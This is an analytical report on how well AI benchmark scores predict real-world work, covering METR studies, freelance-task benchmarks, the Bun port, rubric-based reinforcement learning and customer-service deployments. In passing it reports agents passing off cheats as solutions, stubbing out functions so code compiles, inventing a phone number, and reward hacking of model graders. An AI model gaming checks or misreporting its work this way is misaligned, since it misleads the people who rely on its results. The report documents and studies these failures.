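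Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of METR's November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Even a precisely measured fixed ratio on automatically scored tasks would not reveal that weakness.

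## Do good test results carry over to messy, open-ended work?

The lags calculated from METR's data apply to tasks that a program can score. Whether they also apply to ordinary work depends on *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. For example, a driving test in an empty car park could be fair and repeatable but still pass people who are dangerous in traffic.

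SWE-bench Verified may have the same problem. It consists of 500 real tasks from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its code changes pass the project's automatic tests. A project's maintainers also care whether new code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the program working, and the tests cover only part of that. A model that scores 60% may therefore have produced work the projects could use on fewer than 60% of the tasks.

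Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that turning a task into a benchmark requires specifying it precisely and finding an automatic way to check the result. This removes much of what makes real work hard. Clients often don't know what they want until they have seen a first draft. Colleagues change their minds, websites stop working, and most offices have standards that nobody has written down. Mistakes in real work can also be permanent, whereas testers can reset a simulation.

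Even tests built from paid work leave a lot out. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, but its designers excluded any that required talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait to see whether the work had succeeded, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it alongside two other tests of digital work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems that score higher to be more useful in practice, but the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't show that AI can do a whole job.

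### Would the maintainers accept the code?

In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five AI models. All but 31 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI.

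Reviewers can disagree about good code, so the maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% acceptance would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic ones on average, compared with 35 points without it, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

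Strict reviewing explains little of the gap between the models' automatic test scores and the maintainers' judgments. Maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being acceptable, and they put 85% of the human-written patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch above that threshold as a success, the models still scored only about half as well as on the automatic tests.

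Some rejected patches just had poor style. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the original problem, even though the tests passed. The mix changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches past the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of them had serious faults. With Claude Opus 4, a larger share of the failures were only about code quality. The type of fault matters for reliability because a maintainer can see clumsy code and tidy it up, but may use a patch that doesn't work for weeks before noticing.

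METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments from the maintainers and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. The study is good evidence that test scores overstate how much finished work these models delivered alone, but weaker evidence of how useful they were to someone willing to ask for revisions.

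### Did AI make programmers faster?

METR had earlier measured AI's usefulness by timing people. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result surprised METR's researchers because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

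That slowdown no longer holds, but AI's current effect on developers' speed is unknown. METR (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones in 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect.

The real speedup is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

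The refusals are evidence that developers value the tools, but METR's first trial showed that people are bad at judging how much the tools speed them up. In both experiments a programmer supervised the AI, so the results are about AI assisting programmers rather than working on its own.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents working alone. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to the professional's.

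When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the failed projects and missing or unfinished parts in 36%. Some files wouldn't open, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports results for newer models and an attempt to calculate their time horizons. The attempt failed because the models were no less successful on projects that took people longer. They still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. If length doesn't predict success, the 50% and 99% horizons don't mean much, and the lag between them can't be calculated. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that is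 dependable on five-minute coding tasks will be dependable on other five-minute tasks.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which opened each piece of work and decided whether a client would accept it. The researchers adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about the average success of four older models. On newer models it was far too generous:

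| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how this can happen. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. To discover this, the judge had to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, the kind of work current agents do badly. The judge still ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so a test can be valid for comparing models even if it is not valid for deciding whether to rely on one.

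### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, found a more regular pattern by comparing benchmarks from several fields. On programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models had 50% horizons of between 50 minutes and more than three hours, which doubled every two to six months. On tests of operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. At four months per doubling, they would lag by 21 to 27 months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

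The figures for computer use are rough because METR had only overall scores for the main benchmark and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The benchmark's makers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so part of the delay may have come from one narrow weakness that developers could fix.

All the fields except driving relied on benchmarks, and METR expects real tasks to be harder, partly because AI companies can easily train models on tasks that are easy to score. METR didn't know whether real tasks are harder by a constant factor or whether AI also improves at them more slowly, as the slow-diffusion view requires. A constant factor of ten would delay useful AI by only about 13 months, at four months per doubling.

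### Trials in the real world

Some researchers now test agents on single long jobs outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues call these tests *open-world evaluations*. People can step in if the agent gets stuck, and the researchers read the record of what it did instead of relying on a score. The 17 authors, who include Narayanan and hold a range of views about AI's future, have started a project called CRUX to run these tests regularly.

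In the first trial, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers took eight hours to set up the trial and did two practice runs. In the real run, the agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything for review. Apple approved the app ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and the agent spent most of the rest checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied.

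The AI made two significant errors. It couldn't find login details that the researchers had given it, so someone had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. Apple didn't notice at the time, and the researchers found out only when they later went through the records. The published app also has a sound switch that does nothing.

An automatic test that checked only whether the app was in the store would have counted this run as a complete success, and one that allowed no human help would have counted it as a failure, but neither result would describe the run well. A single run also can't show how often an agent would succeed, and Kapoor and colleagues say these trials are meant to find the upper limit of what AI can do. In this report's terms, the trials measure capability and provide examples of unreliability.

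Anthropic and the company Andon Labs have run a longer trial in which versions of Claude manage a small shop. Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent at one stage lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A later version made a profit every week, according to Anthropic, but journalists from the Wall Street Journal still talked it into giving away all its stock. Andon Labs has since put another agent in charge of a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, where its duties include hiring people.

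In Vending-Bench, the simulated business from an earlier section, capable models make a profit in most runs. Unlike most customers, the journalists were trying to make the real shop fail. But a shop open to the public can't choose its customers, and a few people who know the trick could bankrupt it.

A trial from March 2026 comes closer to AI research. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the CRUX researchers, and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a small neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and tried to pass off cheats as real solutions. One of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it, and the network it trained could do calculations that weren't in the training data. The agent could evidently do the technical work, but it needed someone to keep it working on the actual problem.

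### Half a million lines in 11 days

The port of Bun is the best evidence that AI can do very large real jobs. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with more than 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had Claude Fable 5 translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

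Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and another made the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the changed code, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. After 11 days, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six combinations of operating system and processor. One of those combinations had more than 60,000 tests, with almost 1.4 million separate checks. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks the work would have taken three engineers about a year.

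Sumner's employer sells the model, but other evidence supports his main claim. Willison (2026) looked inside the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new version of Bun was already in use on millions of devices.

The job was enormous, but its goal was unusually clear because the new program had to behave exactly like the old one. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions. Few software projects start with a complete working example of the result and so many ways to check it.

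Sumner also supervised the work closely. He spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude and monitored its progress on most of the 11 days. When he asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced the difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. If no one had noticed, 64 copies could have spread the same mistake through the whole program.

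The port introduced 19 known faults that 1.4 million checks didn't catch. Most were in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the released program, so the step ran during development but not for users. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs, which is an excellent result for a rewrite of this size.

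### Why tests can also make AI look worse

Some test failures have little to do with ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in coding benchmarks often come from the original human fix, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR found this problem in only one of the 27 issues it checked, though that sample is small. An agent can also fail a web task because the site shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, though at work a colleague could solve it in seconds.

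Cost is another reason. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude write a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) that could compile the Linux kernel. Repeating a project like that hundreds of times would be too expensive, so benchmarks use shorter tasks and smaller budgets. They also report an average over all tasks, whereas people at work can choose the tasks that AI does well, as METR's developers did.

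The Remote Labor Index probably underestimated models at first. Agents originally had a budget of $30 per project, but by July 2026 they had $50 ($150 for Fable 5), up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second agent now criticises the work and sends it back for revision before the evaluators see it. The Center for AI Safety reports that this improves the results, since agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

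### Is the gap closing?

The gap between test results and open-ended work is closing quickly on freelance projects. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% in late 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026, when Fable 5 took the lead. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). Some of the increase must come from the larger budgets and the second agent. But better models probably account for much of it, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of testing, although with a larger budget.

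Hinchcliffe puts the doubling time at roughly three months and warns against extrapolating from it. The rate can't double twice more without passing 100%. The last projects may also be much harder than the first, and the benchmark has no projects in which the client changes the brief halfway through.

METR's study of maintainers seems to point the other way. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR considers this weak evidence, because the difference shrinks to four points, with a very large margin of error, when only models that led the field at release are counted. The difference reverses in one of the three projects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

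The gap between test scores and real usefulness can also widen in percentage points while both grow in proportion. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the patches that pass the tests. If the test score rises from 40% to 80%, acceptance rises from 20% to 40%. The gap grows from 20 points to 40, even though both rates have doubled.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the idea that progress on tests fails to carry over to real work. The Bun port supports the fast-takeover forecast most, since the forecast requires AI to do large software projects before it requires AI to run shops. The neural-network trial, where the agents needed a person to keep them from cheating, supports it less. For work that depends on other people or on unstated standards, there are only single trials, which can't show how fast success rates are rising.

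A higher automation rate also does not remove the need for review. Fable 5.2's rate is 41.3%, so a client who gave it ten projects like those in the benchmark would get about six unacceptable results. The picture of GPT-5.5's bathroom suggests that the client might need an expert to identify them.

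## Why does AI improve faster where answers can be checked?

Claude could port Bun in 11 days partly because 1.4 million automatic checks showed where the new program was wrong. A bathroom redesign has no comparable checks. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Some tasks, such as Sudoku puzzles, are far easier to check than to do. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check.

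Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. People can often create these conditions by doing some work in advance. For example, a competition problem is trivial to mark once someone has written the answer key. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, does this for advanced mathematics. Its problems can take experts days to solve, but each has one definite answer that a program can instantly compare with the key.

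Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Wei's example is a new diet, which can be invented in a minute but takes years to test.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's self-driving software, makes a similar argument in *Verifiability*. He says progress on a task depends on whether an AI can practise it. The AI must be able to start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each one.

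### Practice with an automatic marker

The training method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Software gives the model a problem, collects several answers and runs an automatic test on each. It then adjusts the model so that answers like the ones that passed become more likely. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use a version in which the adjustment for each answer depends on its *advantage*:

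advantage = reward − average reward of all the answers to that problem

Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training makes each right answer more likely because its advantage (its reward minus the average) is 0.75, and makes each wrong answer less likely because its advantage is −0.25. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

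The method therefore works on problems that a model can already solve some of the time, and it turns this capability into reliability by training the model to solve them more often. Nobody has to read the answers, so a company can run as much of this practice as it can pay for.

### Trying again until something passes

A checker also helps after training, because an agent can keep trying until an answer passes. Suppose an agent gets each attempt right with probability 60%, and the attempts are independent. With a perfect checker and five tries, its success rate equals its pass@5, the chance that at least one of the five attempts is right, which is about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵).

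Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 first attempts, 60 are right and pass, eight are wrong and pass, and the checker rejects the other 32. So 60 of the 68 accepted answers, or 88%, are right. The agent retries the 32 rejected tasks, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same in every later round.

| Result after up to five tries | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 20% of wrong answers |
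|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 99.0% | 87.9% |
| Wrong answer accepted | 0% | 11.7% |
| Nothing accepted | 1.0% | 0.3% |

If the agent is right with probability p and the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. For 99% of its accepted answers to be right, this agent would need a checker that accepts no more than about 1.5% of wrong answers. With the same checker (f = 20%), a weaker agent that is right only 20% of the time would have 56% of its accepted answers right.

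*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this limit on short programming exercises. It used each exercise's original tests as the checker, and a much larger hidden set of tests to find which passing programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this error because they contained no decimals. Weaker models produced more of these false passes, and some could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however many tries they had. The models tested are now old, but the formula also applies to new ones.

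Extra tries can make the results worse because real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent gets the easy half of its tasks right 95% of the time and the hard half right 25% of the time. Its average is still 60%, and 88% of the answers accepted in the first round are right. But nearly all the remaining tasks are hard, so only about two thirds of the answers accepted in the second round are right. With unlimited tries, the share of all accepted answers that are right falls to 81%.

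Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. They also calculated how many tries are worthwhile when a false pass does harm. When the harm was four times the benefit of a right answer, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computing was free.

The AI judge that the Center for AI Safety tried on freelance projects was a much worse checker for this purpose. It accepted almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as people did, so at most about a third of the projects it accepted were good enough. An agent that retried until this judge accepted its work would mostly deliver bad work.

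Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because a program such as Lean can check every step of a formally written proof. A system can therefore keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing. A proof that passes is correct, provided someone has stated the theorem properly.

### How wide is the gap?

Wei's main evidence for his rule is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to check. This evidence is weak because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to check is unlikely to become popular. A fair comparison has to include work that people judge.

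In 2025, models reached a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad while agents still failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The agents' automation rate has risen steeply since, so work judged by people started far behind but has improved quickly. Motwani and colleagues, citing another study, write that the gap between open-ended and checkable tasks has widened as companies have done more reinforcement learning. Whether it has widened is hard to settle because the tests have no common scale for comparing Olympiad points with a rise in the automation rate.

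Karpathy has since added that models' abilities are also uneven partly because of what AI companies choose to train them on. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-edited record of a talk he gave, he attributes GPT-4's large improvement at chess over its predecessor to the large amount of chess data OpenAI had added. Companies have built many training environments for programming because it is very valuable as well as easy to test. A model that can reorganise a 100,000-line program may still advise someone to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though they need to bring the car.

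AI may therefore be better at mathematics and programming than at other kinds of work partly because companies have prioritized them. That part of the gap could shrink if companies spent more on other work, even if that work were no easier to check.

### Checklists and model graders

More than half of language model use is open-ended, according to a study that Motwani and colleagues cite. To train models for such work, AI companies need a substitute for automatic tests.

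One substitute is a *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. It can then score any number of new answers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) applies the idea to writing, with a reward meant to recognise expert work. But *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models often learn superficial preferences, such as favouring long answers.

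Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the AI-data company Scale AI, used a *rubric* instead, which is a checklist for one particular question. They collected about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. For each one, a strong model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, the model GPT-4o-mini graded each answer against the checklist. In one version of the method, the reward was

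reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a medical question has one criterion of each kind. An answer that meets the first three but also gives the dangerous advice named in the pitfall still scores 2.0 ÷ 2.9, or 69%. In the version that worked best, the grader saw the whole checklist and gave a single mark out of ten.

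This version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than one trained with a grader that had no checklist. Checklists worked less well when the model writing them had no reference answer, so the method still depended partly on outside expertise.

The 31% may be too high, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test. A model that learned to exploit this grader's mistakes in training could have benefited from them again in the test.

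### Higher scores, worse answers

Reward hacking, in which a system gets the reward without doing the task, happens even with automatic tests. Two examples are the empty functions in the Bun port and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tasks.

A model grader offers more opportunities. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its score as a sum:

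score = true quality + effect of the grader's biases + random error

Training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. If a grader rewards length, and adding a paragraph is easier than getting a difficult fact right, the model will learn to add paragraphs.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training. The researchers then took the criteria that the training grader judged newly satisfied and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

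With the weak grader in medicine, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65%. In science it rose from 63% to 75%. The weak grader often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also work at Scale AI, and their weak grader is the one Gunjal and colleagues had used. Some of the earlier improvement may have been real, since on HealthBench the model trained with the weak grader improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of what it had gained. But the results show why a company shouldn't use the same grader for training and for the final test.

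Reward hacking also changes how well retrying works, because the share of wrong answers that pass is no longer fixed. Suppose training raises an agent's accuracy from 60% to 70%, but also teaches it to write wrong answers that pass 80% of the time instead of 20%. Its pass rate rises from 68% to 94%, but the share of passing answers that are right falls from 88% to 74%, so a pass from the more accurate agent is weaker evidence that it did the task.

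Better graders solve only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. Judges that used the checklists preferred the new answers, but judges that assessed the answers as a whole without a checklist preferred the old ones. Most of the checklist criteria rewarded an answer for including something, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the judges were AI models, but the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

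Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes hiding a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same loopholes every time. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how to repair faulty checklists before training begins.

Motwani and colleagues change the grading checklist during training. When they trained a small model to write stories using a single criterion, such as a coherent plot, the stories improved overall for about 100 steps and then got worse, although they kept improving on that criterion. So they add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight. The grader, a frozen copy of the original model, compares two stories at a time instead of scoring each one.

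Training with a fixed checklist stopped helping after a few hundred steps, but this method still helped after 1,000. Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that training can improve writing without an automatic test. The result is modest, though. As the judge, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to those of a model more than three times its size that hadn't been trained this way only 28% of the time, up from 2% before training.

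### Does practising maths improve conversation?

The lack of a test for other work would matter much less if practice on checkable tasks made models better at everything. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained the same small model on 5,000 prompts each time, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The conversation score is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a standard one, adjusted for length.

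| Training | Maths | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems with an automatic check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Half maths, half chat, with a reward model | 78.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| Chat requests with a reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on maths did improve conversation, but more training on checkable questions evidently added little. Another model, trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3% on conversation, hardly better than the one trained on 5,000 maths problems.

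More surprisingly, chat training improved maths and code almost as much as maths training did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Yin and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on human preferences may have learned something about correct reasoning. Maths training kept an advantage only on the hardest competition problems, where the maths-trained model scored 14.3% and the chat-trained model 11.7%.

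The experiment is a limited guide to the most advanced models. The starting model had not yet been trained as an assistant, so much of the rise from 4.3% may come from learning how to answer a request at all. The reward model and the judge may also share some biases. But length and formatting don't explain the whole difference, because chat training kept a clear lead on a second test that adjusts for both.

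AI companies can combine methods. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, includes a study in which using automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

### Can AI learn to judge?

Karpathy thinks almost everything can be made checkable to some extent. He suggests that a council of AI judges could give reasonable marks even for writing. He complains that AI code is often bloated and clumsy, probably because training doesn't reward elegance, but he sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this. In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will attach checklists to their documents to show that several AI models have confirmed the facts and the logic. *AI 2027* also assumes that AI will learn to judge open-ended work.

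There is some evidence for this view. Judging work is often easier than producing it, even for the same model. When Motwani and colleagues had two small models each write several stories and pick the best, the chosen stories were better than the models' usual ones, and the larger model gained more. Graders also improve as models do. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the strong grader gave about a seventh as many false credits as the weak one.

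But a better grader helps little when there is no agreed standard for it to learn. Even experts agree only moderately about the quality of creative writing, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A company can train a model to suit particular readers, but other readers may then like its work less.

In Wei's diet example, a right answer exists but takes years to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about self-driving cars, whose developers had to wait for experience on real roads. An AI judge might learn to predict which diets will work, but nobody could tell its good judgements from its biases until someone compared its predictions with what happened to people on those diets.

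So the gap will probably close sooner for some kinds of work than for others. A doctor can see within minutes that an answer about a medicine leaves out a dangerous interaction, and researchers can turn that judgement into a criterion and use it thousands of times in training. But a plan to reorganise a hospital might get high marks from every grader, human or AI, and still fail two years later.

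## What have companies learned from putting AI agents to work?

Customer service was one of the first jobs that companies tried to hand over to AI. Many customers ask the same simple questions, a wrong answer rarely does much harm, and an employee can take over when the AI gets stuck. Several of these attempts later made the news as failures. In some of the best-known cases, the company's main mistake was about cost or staffing, although people often cite these failures as proof that AI is too unreliable to replace workers.

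### Klarna's chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, launched a customer-service chatbot in early 2024. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, reported that the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and the companies said the chatbot did as much work as 700 full-time staff.

Those 700 people worked for outside suppliers that provide Klarna's customer service, not for Klarna itself. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said Klarna had needed about 3,000 of the suppliers' staff on average, and now needed a little over 2,000. The $40 million Klarna expected to save was the difference between its original budget for these suppliers and what it now planned to spend.

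In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost, which had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Many outlets reported a retreat from AI, but Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported that the new recruitment scheme had only two freelancers so far, and a spokesperson told her that Klarna was "still AI-first". According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski hoped the recruits would eventually replace the few thousand outsourced workers, which would not change the chatbot's share of the work.

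A week later he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the chatbot was doing more work than before. It handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, which he equated to the work of about 800 people. Customer Experience Dive (2025) reported that by November the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million.

These job equivalents are hard to check. The first figures imply about 3,300 conversations per worker per month, and the later ones about 1,600 errands. An errand might take several conversations, so both could be right, but neither is a count of people who lost their jobs. Klarna also measures its savings against what it thinks it would otherwise have spent. Its actual cost for customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, but active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about 10%.

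Complaints about the chatbot were mostly about how little it could do. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it and found that it recited Klarna's documents without making things up and quickly passed him to a person. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester said that customers got generic answers and no help with complicated questions. By these accounts, the chatbot was fairly dependable within a narrow range. Klarna had cut spending too far on the people customers needed for everything else.

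Klarna says customers are as satisfied with its chatbot as with human staff. This doesn't show that the chatbot could handle the remaining chats, because it gets many of the easy questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, while staff get the difficult ones. In May 2025 it handled two thirds of chats, the same share as in its first month, although Klarna said the chatbot had learned to answer some harder questions.

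Siemiatkowski now wants AI to provide basic service and people to provide a "VIP" service, according to CX Foundation (2026). Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that he also expects Klarna to shrink from about 3,000 employees to under 2,000 by 2030. In November 2026 the company announced a broader assistant that shops, returns goods and makes bookings for customers. Both forecasting camps thought AI might still do these everyday errands unreliably in 2029. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* gives no success rate. The assistant is available only to a small group of early users, and it drafts emails for the customer to approve instead of sending them itself.

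### A bank takes back 45 redundancies

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI voice bot was answering calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

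The bank reversed its decision in August and apologised. A spokesperson said in Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that management admitted it hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for months.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls, since the voice bot might have handled 2,000 a week while call volume rose for other reasons. Across 45 jobs, 2,000 calls a week is about nine per person per working day, so a modest increase in demand could have offset the reduction. The bank made a bad staffing forecast, and the union forced it to admit this. Neither account indicates that the voice bot gave wrong answers.

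The reversal soon stopped being a good example of AI failing to replace people. In July 2026, Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* relayed a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people who answered the bank's online chats for Nutun, a contractor in Johannesburg, had lost their jobs. By then the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, although that figure may include customers who gave up. The bank may have found it easier to cut contractors' jobs abroad than those of its own unionised staff.

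AI may not explain every job cut at Commonwealth Bank. The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reports that when the bank cut about 120 jobs in April 2026 during its push to use more AI, the union counted only six as "impacted by automation". Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports later cuts among technology staff, which the union called "savage". Still, the chat jobs disappeared within a year of the reversal, much faster than the decades the slow-diffusion camp expects AI's broader effects to take. Online chat is one of the easier places for AI to spread, because most mistakes do little harm and a person can take over.

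### Salesforce adds fixed rules

Unreliability mattered more at Salesforce, which sells business software, including Agentforce, a product for building AI agents. In autumn 2024 it put its own agents on its customer help site. Salesforce reported that by early July 2025 they had handled more than a million conversations and resolved about 85% of them.

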